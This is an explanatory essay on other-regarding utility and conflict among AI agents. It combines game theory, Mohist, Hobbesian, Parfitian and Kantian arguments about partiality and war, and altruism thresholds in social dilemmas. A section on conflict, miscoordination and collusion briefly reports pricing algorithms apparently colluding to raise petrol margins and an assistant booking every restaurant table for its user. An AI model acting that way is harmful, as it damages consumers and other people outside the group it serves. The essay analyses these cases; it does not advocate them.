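# Other-regarding utility and conflict among AI agents

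## Valuing another agent's payoff, and what counts as conflict

An agent has other-regarding utility when its objective gives weight to other agents' payoffs as well as its own. Economists use the idea to describe people who share with a neighbour or pay to hurt a rival. Computer scientists also apply it to artificial agents, meaning programs that drive, trade, negotiate or run errands for someone and repeatedly interact with programs that do the same for other people.

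AI agents can each serve their own people faithfully and still end up in conflict because those people want different things, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. One natural remedy is to make each agent care about the other agents too. Rothe (2021), in *Thou Shalt Love Thy Neighbor as Thyself When Thou Playest*, surveys how game theorists have modelled altruism and argues for building more of it into AI systems. It is not obvious that this would reduce conflict, partly because "caring about the other agent" can be defined precisely in several ways, and agents that care in these different senses can behave differently.

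### Payoff, utility and equilibrium

An agent's payoff is what it receives from an outcome, not counting any concern for others. Its utility is the number that its choices maximise. The two are the same for a self-interested agent but differ for one that cares about others. *Social preferences*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives the example of a student named Zoë who wins £200 in a lottery, keeps £140 and gives £60 to her flatmate. Her payoff could have been £200 instead of £140, but she has made no mistake, because her utility also rises with her flatmate's money and this is the split she likes best.

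An AI agent usually works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, and its payoff is then whatever it secures for that principal. An assistant that works only for its user and gives no weight to strangers is self-interested in this sense, which need not be sinister.

In the following game, two AI assistants, A and B, work for different users. Each has one free hour and can use it either to secure 1 unit of benefit for its own user or to secure 3 units for the other assistant's user. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

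| | B helps A's user | B serves its own user |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps B's user** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A serves its own user** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both assistants are self-interested. If B helps, A gets 4 by serving its own user and 3 by helping. If B does not help, A gets 1 by serving its own user and 0 by helping. Serving its own user is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both serve their own users and get 1 each.

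That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither assistant can gain utility by changing only its own choice. Mutual help is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents, since either one could raise its utility from 3 to 4 by withdrawing its help. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do. The two-agent version with this ordering of payoffs is called the prisoner's dilemma.

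The appeal of other-regarding utility as a remedy is that it can change the equilibrium without changing the hours, the users or the benefits. It can do this because an equilibrium is defined by utility, which depends on what the assistants value.

### Three forms of altruism

Write p₁ and p₂ for the payoffs of two agents and U₁ and U₂ for their utilities. The simplest form adds a share of the other's payoff to one's own:

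U₁ = p₁ + α p₂

α is the altruism coefficient. At 0 the agent is self-interested, at 1 it gives both payoffs equal weight, and below 0 it is spiteful. The coefficient is meaningful only if the two payoffs are on a common scale. If B's payoff is measured in pence and A's in pounds, the same attitude needs an α a hundred times smaller than if both were in pounds.

This additive form also appears under other descriptions. In a model by Hoefer and Skopalik, included in Rothe's survey, each agent has an altruism level between 0 and 1 and minimises a weighted average of its personal cost and everyone's total cost. With two agents this is the additive form, because an agent's own cost is in both parts of the average and so counts fully, while the other's cost is weighted by the altruism level.

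The mixing form takes weight away from oneself as it gives weight to the other:

U₁ = (1 − α) p₁ + α p₂

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) define altruism this way in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, a study of cars that merge into a lane. For any α below 1, a mixing coefficient of α produces the same choices as an additive coefficient of α / (1 − α). A mixing coefficient of ½ therefore gives both agents' payoffs equal weight, while an additive coefficient of ½ gives the other agent's payoff half the weight of one's own, so two papers that both report "α = 0.5" may be describing agents with quite different attitudes.

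At α = 1 no translation exists. Two additive altruists then share the objective p₁ + p₂, while two mixing altruists swap objectives, so the first maximises only p₂ and the second only p₁. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among neighbors*, finds the same difference between two versions of the golden rule. Under "love thy neighbour as thyself", each person should maximise the sum, while under "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", each should maximise the neighbour's payoff.

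His example is a pair of friends who like cheap scotch. Each could buy the other an expensive bottle for $80, which the recipient values at $60. If the friends maximise the sum of their payoffs, neither buys, because each gift would lose $20 overall. If they exchange objectives, both buy, because each wants the other to receive a bottle, and both end up $20 worse off than if neither had bought. Exchanging objectives doesn't cause this harm in the game of the two assistants, because help there adds more to the recipient's payoff than it takes from the giver's.

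In the nested form an agent cares about how satisfied the other is, and the other's satisfaction may itself include concern for the first agent:

U₁ = p₁ + α U₂ and U₂ = p₂ + α U₁

Each utility now appears in the definition of the other. To solve the pair, put the second equation into the first, which gives U₁ = p₁ + α p₂ + α² U₁, and collect the U₁ terms:

U₁ = (p₁ + α p₂) / (1 − α²)

The numerator is the additive form. The denominator comes from feedback between the agents. A is pleased by B's gain, B is pleased that A is pleased, and each round trip adds α² times as much utility as the one before. When 0 ≤ α < 1, these additions shrink toward zero, and the feedback multiplies all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, which doesn't change its choices. So two agents who care about each other's utility behave exactly as if they cared about each other's payoff, with the same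 α.

The table shows A's utility in the assistants' game under each form.

| Outcome (payoffs of A, B) | Additive, α = ½ | Additive, α = 1 | Mixing, α = ½ | Mixing, α = 1 | Nested, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help (3, 3) | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only A helps (0, 4) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Only B helps (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5.33 |
| Neither helps (1, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

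The nested form has no column for α = 1 because the equations would then be U₁ = p₁ + U₂ and U₂ = p₂ + U₁, which can both hold only if the payoffs sum to zero. As α approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the utilities grow without limit. Mutual help, for example, is worth 6 at α = ½, 30 at α = 0.9 and 300 at α = 0.99.

When the weight exceeds 1, a solution exists again, but it is absurd. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) discuss an example by the economist David Pearce in which each agent puts a weight of 2 on the other's utility. In the solution, both utilities rise when either agent's own source of enjoyment shrinks. With the assistants' payoffs, mutual help scores −3 and mutual refusal scores −1, even though the two are supposed to adore each other.

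The more agents there are, the less weight each can put on the others before the system stops giving every agent one definite utility. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses a branch of matrix theory to work out when such a system does give one. Roughly, an agent's own term has to outweigh all its concerns for others combined. For eleven agents who put the same weight on one another, that weight must be below one tenth.

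Geary and colleagues avoid some of this by nesting the mixing form, so that U₁ = (1 − α₁) p₁ + α₁ U₂, and likewise for the other agent with its own coefficient α₂. The solution is

U₁ = [(1 − α₁) p₁ + α₁ (1 − α₂) p₂] / (1 − α₁α₂)

and it fails only when both coefficients are exactly 1. Each agent then wants nothing except what the other wants, the equations reduce to U₁ = U₂, and the payoffs drop out altogether. This version also has an odd feature that the additive one lacks: how much an agent cares about its partner's payoff depends on the partner's own altruism. Suppose α₂ = 1, so that the second agent cares only about the first agent's utility. The formula then collapses to U₁ = p₁. The first agent, however generous its coefficient, acts selfishly, because its partner takes no satisfaction in p₂ and there is nothing there for it to care about.

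Ray and Vohra also prove that if agents affect one another only through their utilities, and the system of utilities is well behaved, then in every equilibrium no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. The agents do not even need to like each other. But the first assumption is very restrictive, and most situations that lead to conflict violate it. In the assistants' game, for example, B's action changes A's payoff directly, whatever B feels about it. Ray and Vohra show that a prisoner's dilemma can fit their framework only if one of the theorem's conditions is dropped.

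Outside that special case, giving weight to others' payoffs does not guarantee a better outcome. Rothe reports work by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues on games in which the worst equilibrium is worse, relative to the best possible outcome, when players are altruistic than when they are selfish. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), a group of altruists can end with a lower total payoff than a selfish or even a spiteful group, but only when the equilibrium is unstable.

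### How an AI agent could come to value others' payoffs

Designers can most directly make an agent value another's payoff when the agent is trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and since the designer writes the reward, she can add α times the other agent's reward to it. Hammond and colleagues list several related methods that have improved cooperation in simulated social dilemmas, including a built-in dislike of unequal results and a penalty for inefficiency. These are also other-regarding, but a dislike of inequality differs from an altruism coefficient because it can make an agent place a negative value on a partner's gain.

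Nobody writes down a language-model agent's objective as a formula. Developers can shape it through the text a model learns from, or through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Hammond and colleagues suggest using the data and the training process to weaken traits that breed conflict, such as vengefulness or a habit of treating every gain as someone else's loss. Giving the agent an instruction takes even less effort. A user can tell an assistant to count strangers' interests half as much as her own, but one has to measure whether it then acts like an agent with α = ½. All these methods assume a developer or user who wants the agent to be other-regarding, and Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much where private, self-interested actors build the agents independently.

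An assistant may help another user without valuing that user's payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "altruism" for acts done out of concern for another's good, and the same acts can have other causes.

Repetition is the most familiar of them. Suppose the two assistants are self-interested and meet every day, and each helps only as long as the other has always helped. An assistant that stops helping gains 1 on the first day (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 on every day after that (1 instead of 3). If it expects the meetings to continue, it helps even though α = 0. Bergstrom recalls the folk theorem, the general result that almost any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium when players meet repeatedly, see what the others do and can reward or punish it.

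AI agents may have a further reason to cooperate that people rarely have, since they often meet near-copies of themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe how a self-interested agent might reason that a sufficiently similar opponent will choose as it does, so its own cooperation is evidence that the opponent will cooperate too. Decision theorists dispute whether this reasoning is sound.

To tell these motives apart, we have to vary the situation, for example by having the agent meet an unfamiliar partner once, with no observer. An agent that values the other's payoff should still help, while one that was protecting its reputation should stop, provided it believes the meeting is the last. Refusing to help doesn't prove that an agent places no value on the other's payoff. In our game, an assistant with an additive α of 0.2 refuses because the stranger's gain of 3 units adds only 0.6 to its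 utility, while giving up 1 unit for its own user lowers it by 1.

### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how much their objectives overlap. They define conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents whose objectives partly agree and partly clash, which means any outcome off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. The two assistants who end with 1 each are in conflict by this definition because they could have had 3 each. So are armies at war and fleets that empty a fishery. Hammond and colleagues also give an example close to ours, in which an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

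The phrase "costly conflict" makes the same idea explicit, since it refers to an outcome that all the agents involved like less than another one available to them. Losing a game of chess does not meet this definition, because although the players are rivals, no other result would have been better for both of them.

Miscoordination is failure between agents whose aims are compatible. Hammond and colleagues tested it in simulated traffic with two fine-tuned versions of the language model GPT-3.5. One was trained on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Neither had anything to gain from blocking an ambulance, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning.

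Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. One study found that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. Drivers would hardly have benefited if the sellers had cared more about each other's profits.

Other-regarding utility can move a case from one of these classes to another. When two additive altruists reach α = 1, their objectives are identical, so any remaining failure between them is miscoordination by definition. Hammond and colleagues tentatively forecast that miscoordination will recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. If they are right, turning a conflict into a coordination problem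 is progress, not just relabelling, even before anyone has solved the coordination problem.

Altruism also changes which outcomes count as costly conflict. Suppose only B helps, giving payoffs of 4 to A's user and 0 to B's. If the assistants are self-interested, this is not a costly conflict, because A could not do better. If both have an additive α of ½, A's utility is 4 and B's is 2, while mutual help would give each of them 4.5. Both would then prefer mutual help, so the outcome counts as a costly conflict even though the users' payoffs have not changed. For α between 0 and 1, an outcome that is costly in payoffs is also costly in utilities, because whatever leaves both users worse off leaves both assistants with less utility. This can fail when the agents are spiteful. Anyone claiming that altruism has reduced conflict therefore needs to specify whether they measure it by payoff or by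 utility, and payoff is the natural measure for the people the agents serve.

Authors also differ over what "conflict" means. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that many use the term more narrowly than they do. Geary and colleagues use it for cases where two drivers have not settled who leads and who follows, and so arrive at different equilibria. By this definition, two cars that wait for each other are in conflict as much as two that collide. Hammond and colleagues would call the same standstill miscoordination if the cars had identical objectives.

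## The argument that partiality causes war

People have blamed war on a lack of care for outsiders for at least 2,400 years. The classic version of the argument comes from the Mohists, followers of the Chinese thinker Mozi, who was active from the late 5th to the early 4th century BCE, when several large states were trying to conquer their neighbours and unite the Chinese world. Three chapters of the *Mozi*, a collection probably written by his disciples, defend a doctrine called *jian ai*. Some translators render this as "universal love", but Chris Fraser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*, prefers "inclusive care" because *ai* in these chapters usually means a dispassionate concern for someone's welfare. On that reading, the doctrine is about how much weight to give other people's welfare, which is also what the altruism coefficient represents.

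### The argument and how much it demands

The online Chinese Text Project carries an English translation of the second of these chapters. Mozi begins it with a list of the world's calamities, and mutual attacks among states come first. He goes on, in *Universal Love II*, to blame feudal lords who "have learned only to love their own states and not those of others". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

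1. Attacks by one state on another are among the greatest harms in the world.
2. Rulers attack because they care about their own state and not about the state they attack.
3. A ruler who cared about other states as he does about his own would not attack them.
4. People should therefore replace partiality with impartial care.

The Mohists defended the first premise by comparing war with ordinary crime. As Loy (2021) recounts in *The Nature and Scope of Mohist Morality*, they argued that stealing peaches from an orchard is wrong, taking horses from a stable is worse, and murdering an innocent person for his clothes is worse still, because each crime does more injury than the last. Yet gentlemen who condemned all these crimes praised rulers for attacking whole states.

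The argument is shakier for disloyal ministers and undutiful sons, who are also on the list of calamities. Loy contends in *On the Argument for Jian'ai* (2013) that it has a critical flaw, which Dan Robins summarises in *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*. The Mohists trace every item on the list to people harming others for their own gain, but a son can fail in his duties without harming his father. Robins replies that only one of the three chapters treats bad sons this way. Their disagreement doesn't affect the case of war, where one side plainly harms the other.

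A more serious gap is between the third premise and the conclusion. The Mohists contrast inclusive care with *bie*, or exclusion, which Fraser explains as disregarding outsiders altogether rather than caring about them somewhat less. They compare an altruism coefficient of 1 with a coefficient of 0 and never seriously consider the values in between. Suppose the attacker would gain 2 units from a conquest and the victim would lose 6. A ruler who gave the victim's payoff a weight above one third would not attack. So the argument shows at most that rulers should care about foreigners to some degree.

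It is also unclear what impartial care requires people to do. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mozi*, Loy distinguishes three readings. The mildest requires people to be as unwilling to harm strangers as to harm their associates. A more demanding one requires them to help strangers in urgent need as much as they would help associates in urgent need. The strictest requires them to benefit strangers as much as associates, and others as much as themselves. The mildest reading is enough to stop wars of conquest, but the third chapter lists further benefits of impartial care, including that the strong will look after the weak.

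Fraser notices a similar gap between the Mohists' slogans, which call for equal concern, and their examples, which mostly describe looking after one's family, helping neighbours and leaving other people in peace. Later Mohists explained the difference by distinguishing care from benefit. They said we should care equally about everyone but do more for those closer to us.

A single altruism coefficient can't express the position that an assistant should put its user first without harming anyone else. In the additive form, U₁ = p₁ + α p₂, a unit that the other agent loses counts as much as a unit that it gains. An assistant with a low α will neglect strangers and may also harm them when its user would profit. An assistant with α = 1 gives its own user no priority, and it will still harm a stranger whenever its user gains more than the stranger loses. A designer who wants both priority for the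 user and no harm to others needs a separate rule against harm. Weighting others' losses more heavily than their gains would make harm rarer but would not rule it out.

### Choosing a caretaker

The Mohists also wanted to persuade people who had no impartial feelings. They asked their audience to imagine leaving on a long journey and having to entrust their family to either someone committed to impartial care or someone committed to partiality. The Mohists thought that everyone would choose the impartial person, and they accused people who scoffed at the doctrine of rejecting in words what they would choose in practice.

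Loy reports two objections. First, most possible caretakers are neither perfectly impartial nor wholly indifferent to outsiders, so the best choice might be a person of ordinary loyalties who is fond of one's children. Second, as Chad Hansen and Bryan Van Norden point out, the example gives partial people a reason to want impartiality in others, but no reason to practise it. Loy suggests that the Mohists may have needed only the weaker conclusion that even partial people have reason to spread the doctrine.

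The game of the two assistants from the previous section illustrates the second objection. Each assistant has an hour, which it can use to secure 1 unit for its own user or 3 for the other's. A's user gets 4 if her own assistant is loyal and B is impartial, 3 if both are impartial and 1 if both are loyal. So she should choose a loyal assistant for herself and hope that everyone else's is impartial. If B's user reasons the same way, both users get 1.

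Fraser thinks the Mohists overlooked this because they assumed everyone was choosing a *dao*, a way of life for the whole community. On that assumption, asking for impartiality from everyone except oneself makes no sense. The assumption fits a regulator who sets one standard for all assistants, and who would rightly prefer 3 each to 1 each, but not a customer buying a single assistant.

### Attacking out of fear

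The Mohists gave a reason to doubt the second premise. They argued at length to warlike rulers that aggression is against even the aggressor's interests. When rulers pointed to states that had grown by conquest, the Mohists replied, as Loy recounts, that nobody would call a medicine effective if it cured only four or five patients out of many thousands. If war rarely benefits the aggressor, a ruler who cares only about his own state and judges its interests correctly will usually not attack. Many wars would then come from bad judgement rather than partiality.

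Thomas Hobbes gave another reason in *Leviathan* (1651). He named three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, the desire for glory, and "diffidence" (distrust). Without a common power to keep people in check, nobody can be sure what their neighbours intend, and some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would happily live within modest bounds, but if they only defend themselves, they will eventually fall to someone who has grown stronger by attacking. Hobbes concluded that striking first is the most reasonable way for them, too, to be safe.

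We illustrate his argument with the following game. Two rulers each decide whether to attack or hold back, and the table gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −4, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, −4 | 1, 1 |

Neither ruler is greedy, because each values peace at 4 and an easy conquest at only 3. Let q be the probability A assigns to B attacking. If A is self-interested, holding back is worth 4(1 − q) − 4q, or 4 − 8q, and attacking is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, so attacking is better when q is above 1/6. B faces the same calculation. If B suspects that A is nervous, B has more reason to attack, which gives A more reason to be nervous.

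Now suppose that both rulers are impartial, with an additive α of 1, so that each maximises the sum of the two payoffs. Peace is worth 8 to them, a one-sided attack −1 and an open war 2. Holding back is worth 8 − 9q and attacking −1 + 3q, so A attacks only if q is above 3/4. Impartiality makes A much less willing to attack, but if each ruler is sure that the other will attack, both still do, because in this game a surprise conquest destroys more than a war between two armies that are ready for each other. By the definitions of the previous section, that war would be miscoordination, since the two rulers want exactly the same thing.

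So the third premise is false as a general claim, although the Mohists were right that partiality makes war more likely in a situation like this one. The game also suggests that other rulers need to see that a ruler cares. A's concern for B affects only A's own choice unless B can see it. When B can see it, B has less to fear, so A has less reason to expect an attack. The bargaining model of war describes other ways, besides fear, that partial rulers can end up in a war neither wanted.

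### Impartial rulers who fight, and those who need defending

The Mohists accepted that an impartial ruler could sometimes go to war. Rulers who enjoyed war reminded them that the ancient sage kings, whom everyone admired, had done so. The Mohists answered that the sage kings had fought to overthrow wicked tyrants, and that such punishment was different from aggression. They even cited the sage king Yu's campaign against the unruly Miao tribes as an example of impartial concern for the people of the world.

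This follows from giving everyone's payoff the same weight. A ruler who does so will reject any war that harms his victims more than it benefits him, but he will accept a war that he thinks saves more than it destroys. He may even start a war that a selfish ruler would avoid, because a selfish ruler has no interest in rescuing a tyrant's subjects. Much then depends on who judges the harms and benefits. Loy notes that the Mohists never spelled out a clear test of a just war in the chapter where they drew the distinction. They relied instead on supernatural signs that Heaven had given the ruler a mandate, which an ambitious ruler could easily claim to have seen.

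A different problem arises when only one side is impartial. In the game of the two assistants, an impartial A will help even when it knows that B won't, because payoffs of 0 and 4 add up to more than payoffs of 1 and 1. This is the right choice by A's standard, but A's user receives nothing. A state that was impartial in the same way would be easy for its neighbours to plunder.

The Mohists sent members trained in siege defence to small states under threat, and Loy compares them to an international rescue organisation. The last part of the *Mozi* is a military manual whose chapters, as listed by the Chinese Text Project, cover defence against ladders, tunnels, flooding and massed assaults.

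In a story from chapter 50, Mozi hears that the engineer Gongshu Ban has built ladders for the king of Chu to use against the small state of Song. He walks ten days to reach the king and argues that the attack would be wrong. The king agrees but intends to go ahead anyway, since he already has the ladders. Mozi then takes off his belt, lays it out as a city wall and invites Gongshu to attack it in a mock siege. Gongshu tries nine methods of attack and Mozi defeats them all. When Mozi adds that 300 of his disciples are waiting on the walls of Song with his equipment, the king gives up the plan.

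Whether or not it is true, the story shows the limits of the Mohists' main argument. Mozi persuaded the king that attacking Song was wrong, but the king gave up the attack only when Mozi showed him that it would fail. Although the Mohists cared impartially about Song, the king remained as partial as before and spared the city out of self-interest.

### The Confucian objection, and Parfit's parents

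Mencius, a Confucian who lived about a century after Mozi, thought that impartial care amounted to renouncing one's own father, and called Mozi a beast for teaching it. Confucians believe that morality begins with children's special devotion to their parents. Jiang's *Oneness and Its Discontent* illustrates the difference between the two schools with two stories. In the first, a duke boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he reported his father for stealing a sheep, and Confucius answers that among his own people, fathers and sons cover up for each other. In the second, the son of Fu Tun, a Mohist leader, commits murder, and the king of Qin offers to spare him because Fu Tun is too old to have another son. Fu Tun refuses and has his son put to death under the Mohists' own law.

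Some critics granted that impartial care was good but thought it impossible. Loy describes an opponent in the *Mozi* who compares it to picking up a mountain and leaping over a river with it. The Mohists replied that rulers had already led their subjects to do harder things, such as eating less, wearing coarse clothing and charging into flames. They argued that with the right example and rewards, people could learn to practise impartial care within a generation. Fraser finds this fairly convincing if the aim is only for people to treat one another well, but thinks that making us care about strangers exactly as we care about ourselves would take extraordinary social engineering.

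The objection from human nature is weaker for artificial agents, because a designer can write any α into a reward. The moral objection is harder to answer. If a user is entitled to some loyalty from her assistant, as a father is from his son, then it wrongs her to give every stranger the same weight as her, even if such an assistant would be easy to build.

The Mohists answered this too, arguing that a good son wants other people to treat his parents well, and that the best way to bring this about is to treat their parents well first, so that they return the kindness. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion using a case about two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either give her own child a benefit or give the other's child a somewhat greater one. Whatever the other parent does, each does better for her own child by choosing the first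 option. But if both choose it, both children receive less than if both parents had chosen the second.

The case has the same structure as the game of the two assistants. The users correspond to the children, 1 unit to the smaller benefit, and 3 units to the greater one. The social dilemma arises even if each assistant is as devoted to its user as a good parent is to a child.

Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person is certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. He did not think this refuted the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interest, because that theory only tells individuals how to act. But a morality is supposed to work for a whole group, so he concluded that ordinary morality, which tells parents to put their own children first, needs revision. When all parents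 putting their own children first would be worse for every child, he thought they should instead all do what is better for every child. They can still love their own children most, because the revision changes how they should act but not their aims. Parfit held that a parent has this duty only if they believe enough others will do their part, so nobody is required to be the only impartial parent.

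This argument is better than the caretaker argument because it starts from what partial people want and shows that they get less of it. But it holds only where each side can do more for the other's people than for its own. If each assistant could secure 1 unit for its own user and only half a unit for the other's, two loyal assistants would do better than two that traded favours. Parents usually know their own children's needs best, which may be the most practical defence of the Confucian position. Parfit's parents also do no violence. They lose a benefit they could have had, so their situation is a costly conflict in the sense of the previous section, but war requires something more, such as the fear that Hobbes described.

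The Mohists' good son has an advantage over Parfit's parents because he expects other people to repay him, while the parents choose only once and cannot communicate. But if he acts only for repayment, he is an example of cooperation through repetition and does not value other people's parents for their own sake.

### Disorder from moral disagreement

The *Mozi* contains a second explanation of conflict, which doesn't depend on a lack of care. In the chapters on "exalting unity", the Mohists describe a time before there were rulers or laws. Each person had his own standard of *yi*, or what is right, and condemned everyone else's. Families broke apart, and people harmed one another with water, fire and poison. They let spare food rot instead of sharing it and kept good teachings to themselves. The disorder ended only when the worthiest person became ruler and used a hierarchy of officials to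 teach and enforce a single standard.

Loy (2005), in *On a Gedankenexperiment in the Mozi Core Chapters*, reads the Mohist story as a thought experiment about what would happen without government, whatever the Mohists believed about the actual past. He points out that it doesn't require a gloomy view of human nature, since the people in it are, if anything, too moralistic. They fight because each believes the others are wicked, whereas the people in Hobbes's state of nature fight over gain, safety and reputation.

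According to the first diagnosis, an attacker knows he is hurting others and doesn't mind, so the remedy is to make him care about them. According to the second, he believes he is doing right and that his opponents deserve to suffer. Caring more about others may not stop him, and may even encourage him if he thinks he is saving people from a corrupt way of life. So the Mohists propose a different remedy: giving everyone the same standard of right. Agents can weigh everyone's good equally and still clash over what that good is.

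Loy questions why there would be as many standards as people without rulers, and suggests that the Mohists need only the weaker claim that many people would disagree with many others. He adds that even if order is impossible when everyone disagrees with everyone else, it doesn't follow that order requires everyone to agree. A standard shared by the rulers and a large enough majority might be sufficient.

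Loy's most interesting objection concerns states. Several countries, each united behind its own standard and too strong for the others to attack without unacceptable losses, could presumably agree to a ceasefire and live in reasonable order at home. One version of the Mohist text contains a reply of sorts. Its writer thinks order within each state is not enough, because people everywhere approve of their own state and condemn the others, so the fighting continues between states. Loy considers this a contentious assumption about how groups behave when they know that power is balanced. The two diagnoses are also similar here, because people who condemn other states simply for being other states are showing partiality as much as moral disagreement.

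The Mohists don't explain how people who disagree about everything could agree on who is worthiest to rule, as their solution requires. Fraser worries that the system depends too heavily on the character of its leaders and seems to cover all judgements of right and wrong, rather than just a few rules that everyone needs.

### Kant's reliance on law

Immanuel Kant proposed a remedy that requires neither impartial care nor a shared morality. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because the threat never goes away, so people have to establish peace. He wanted every state to have a republican constitution, which would require the consent of the citizens who would fight in a war and pay for it. He also wanted free states to join a federation, and foreigners to have a right to visit other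 countries without meeting hostility. He insisted that this last right was a matter of law, not philanthropy.

Kant claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a working state, as long as they were intelligent. They could remain selfish and would only have to design laws under which their aims held one another in check. The Mohists also used rewards and punishments, but mainly to make people better.

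In the game of the two assistants, suppose a law fines an assistant's user 2 units whenever the assistant refuses to help. If B helps, A now gets 2 by serving its own user and 3 by helping. If B doesn't help, A gets −1 by serving its own user and 0 by helping. Helping is then A's best choice whatever B does, even though α is still 0.

Someone has to collect the fine, however. Within a state, the government can do it. Kant thought reason called for a world republic to do the same among states, but he expected states to refuse to join one. He settled for a league that could not force its members to obey, and he admitted that war might still break out at any time.

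## How much altruism resolves a social dilemma

Kant's remedy changes what people receive, while altruism leaves the payoffs alone and changes how much weight agents give to each other's. In a simple game, we can calculate how much weight is enough to resolve the dilemma. For the two assistants it is one third. Small changes to the payoffs can raise it to 1, and in some games no weight below 1 is enough.

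### Two thresholds

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each either cooperate or defect. Both receive R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, it receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

Now give each agent the additive utility, its own payoff plus α times the other's. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth R + αR and defecting is worth T + αS. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

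α ≥ (T − R) / (R − S)

If the other agent defects, cooperating is worth S + αT and defecting is worth P + αP, so cooperating is at least as good when

α ≥ (P − S) / (T − P)

Each fraction is what an agent gives up by cooperating, divided by what the other agent gains. For example, an agent that gives up 1 unit to give the other 3 needs a coefficient of at least one third.

The first threshold is below 1 exactly when 2R > T + S, meaning two cooperators receive more in total than a cooperator and a defector. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) lists this inequality among the standard conditions for a social dilemma. The second threshold is below 1 only when T + S > 2P, meaning that cooperating with a defector also raises the total. The standard conditions don't require this second inequality, but whether it holds greatly affects what altruism can achieve.

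### Three prisoner's dilemmas

The games in this table are our illustrations. Compared with the first game, the second has a higher temptation and the third has a milder punishment.

| T, R, P, S | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Game at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Cooperating is always best |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Chicken |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Stag Hunt |

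In the first game, between the two assistants, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does. The level of altruism needed to cooperate is therefore the same against a cooperator as against a defector. Both agents defect if they give the other's payoff less than one third of the weight they give their own, and both cooperate if they give it more, with no intermediate range in which the dilemma is only partly resolved.

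In the second game, an agent with α = 0.5 gets a utility of 4.5 from mutual cooperation but 5 from defecting against a cooperator. Against a defector, it gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It has two equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator's own payoff is 0 and the defector's is 5.

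If nothing tells the agents which of them should give way, they may both choose at random. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each cooperates with the probability p that leaves the other indifferent between its two options:

4.5p + 2.5(1 − p) = 5p + 1.5(1 − p)

The solution is p = 2/3, so each agent defects one time in three and both defect one time in nine. Their average payoff is about 2.56, compared with 1 for two self-interested agents and 3 for two agents that always cooperate. Mutual defection becomes rarer as the coefficient rises, falling from about 72% of the time at α = 0.3 to zero at α = 2/3.

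In the third game, a different problem remains at α = 0.5. An agent facing a cooperator gets 4.5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, but an agent facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Each agent now wants to do the same as the other, as in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together but either may go off alone after a hare. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

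An agent with α = 0.5 will cooperate in this game only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. At α = 0.9, a probability of about 11% is enough. But if each agent is certain that the other will defect, both will defect at any α below 1, because an agent that cooperated alone would lose 2 units and the other would gain 2, leaving the total unchanged.

### Greed, fear and the agents in between

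We can predict from the payoffs which of these problems a game will leave. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) call the preference for exploiting a cooperator over cooperating with it (T > R) "greed", and the preference for mutual defection over cooperating alone (P > S) "fear". If the gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, is larger than the loss from cooperating alone, P − S, the threshold against a cooperator is the higher one, and agents with coefficients between the two thresholds play Chicken. If P − S is larger, these agents play a Stag Hunt.

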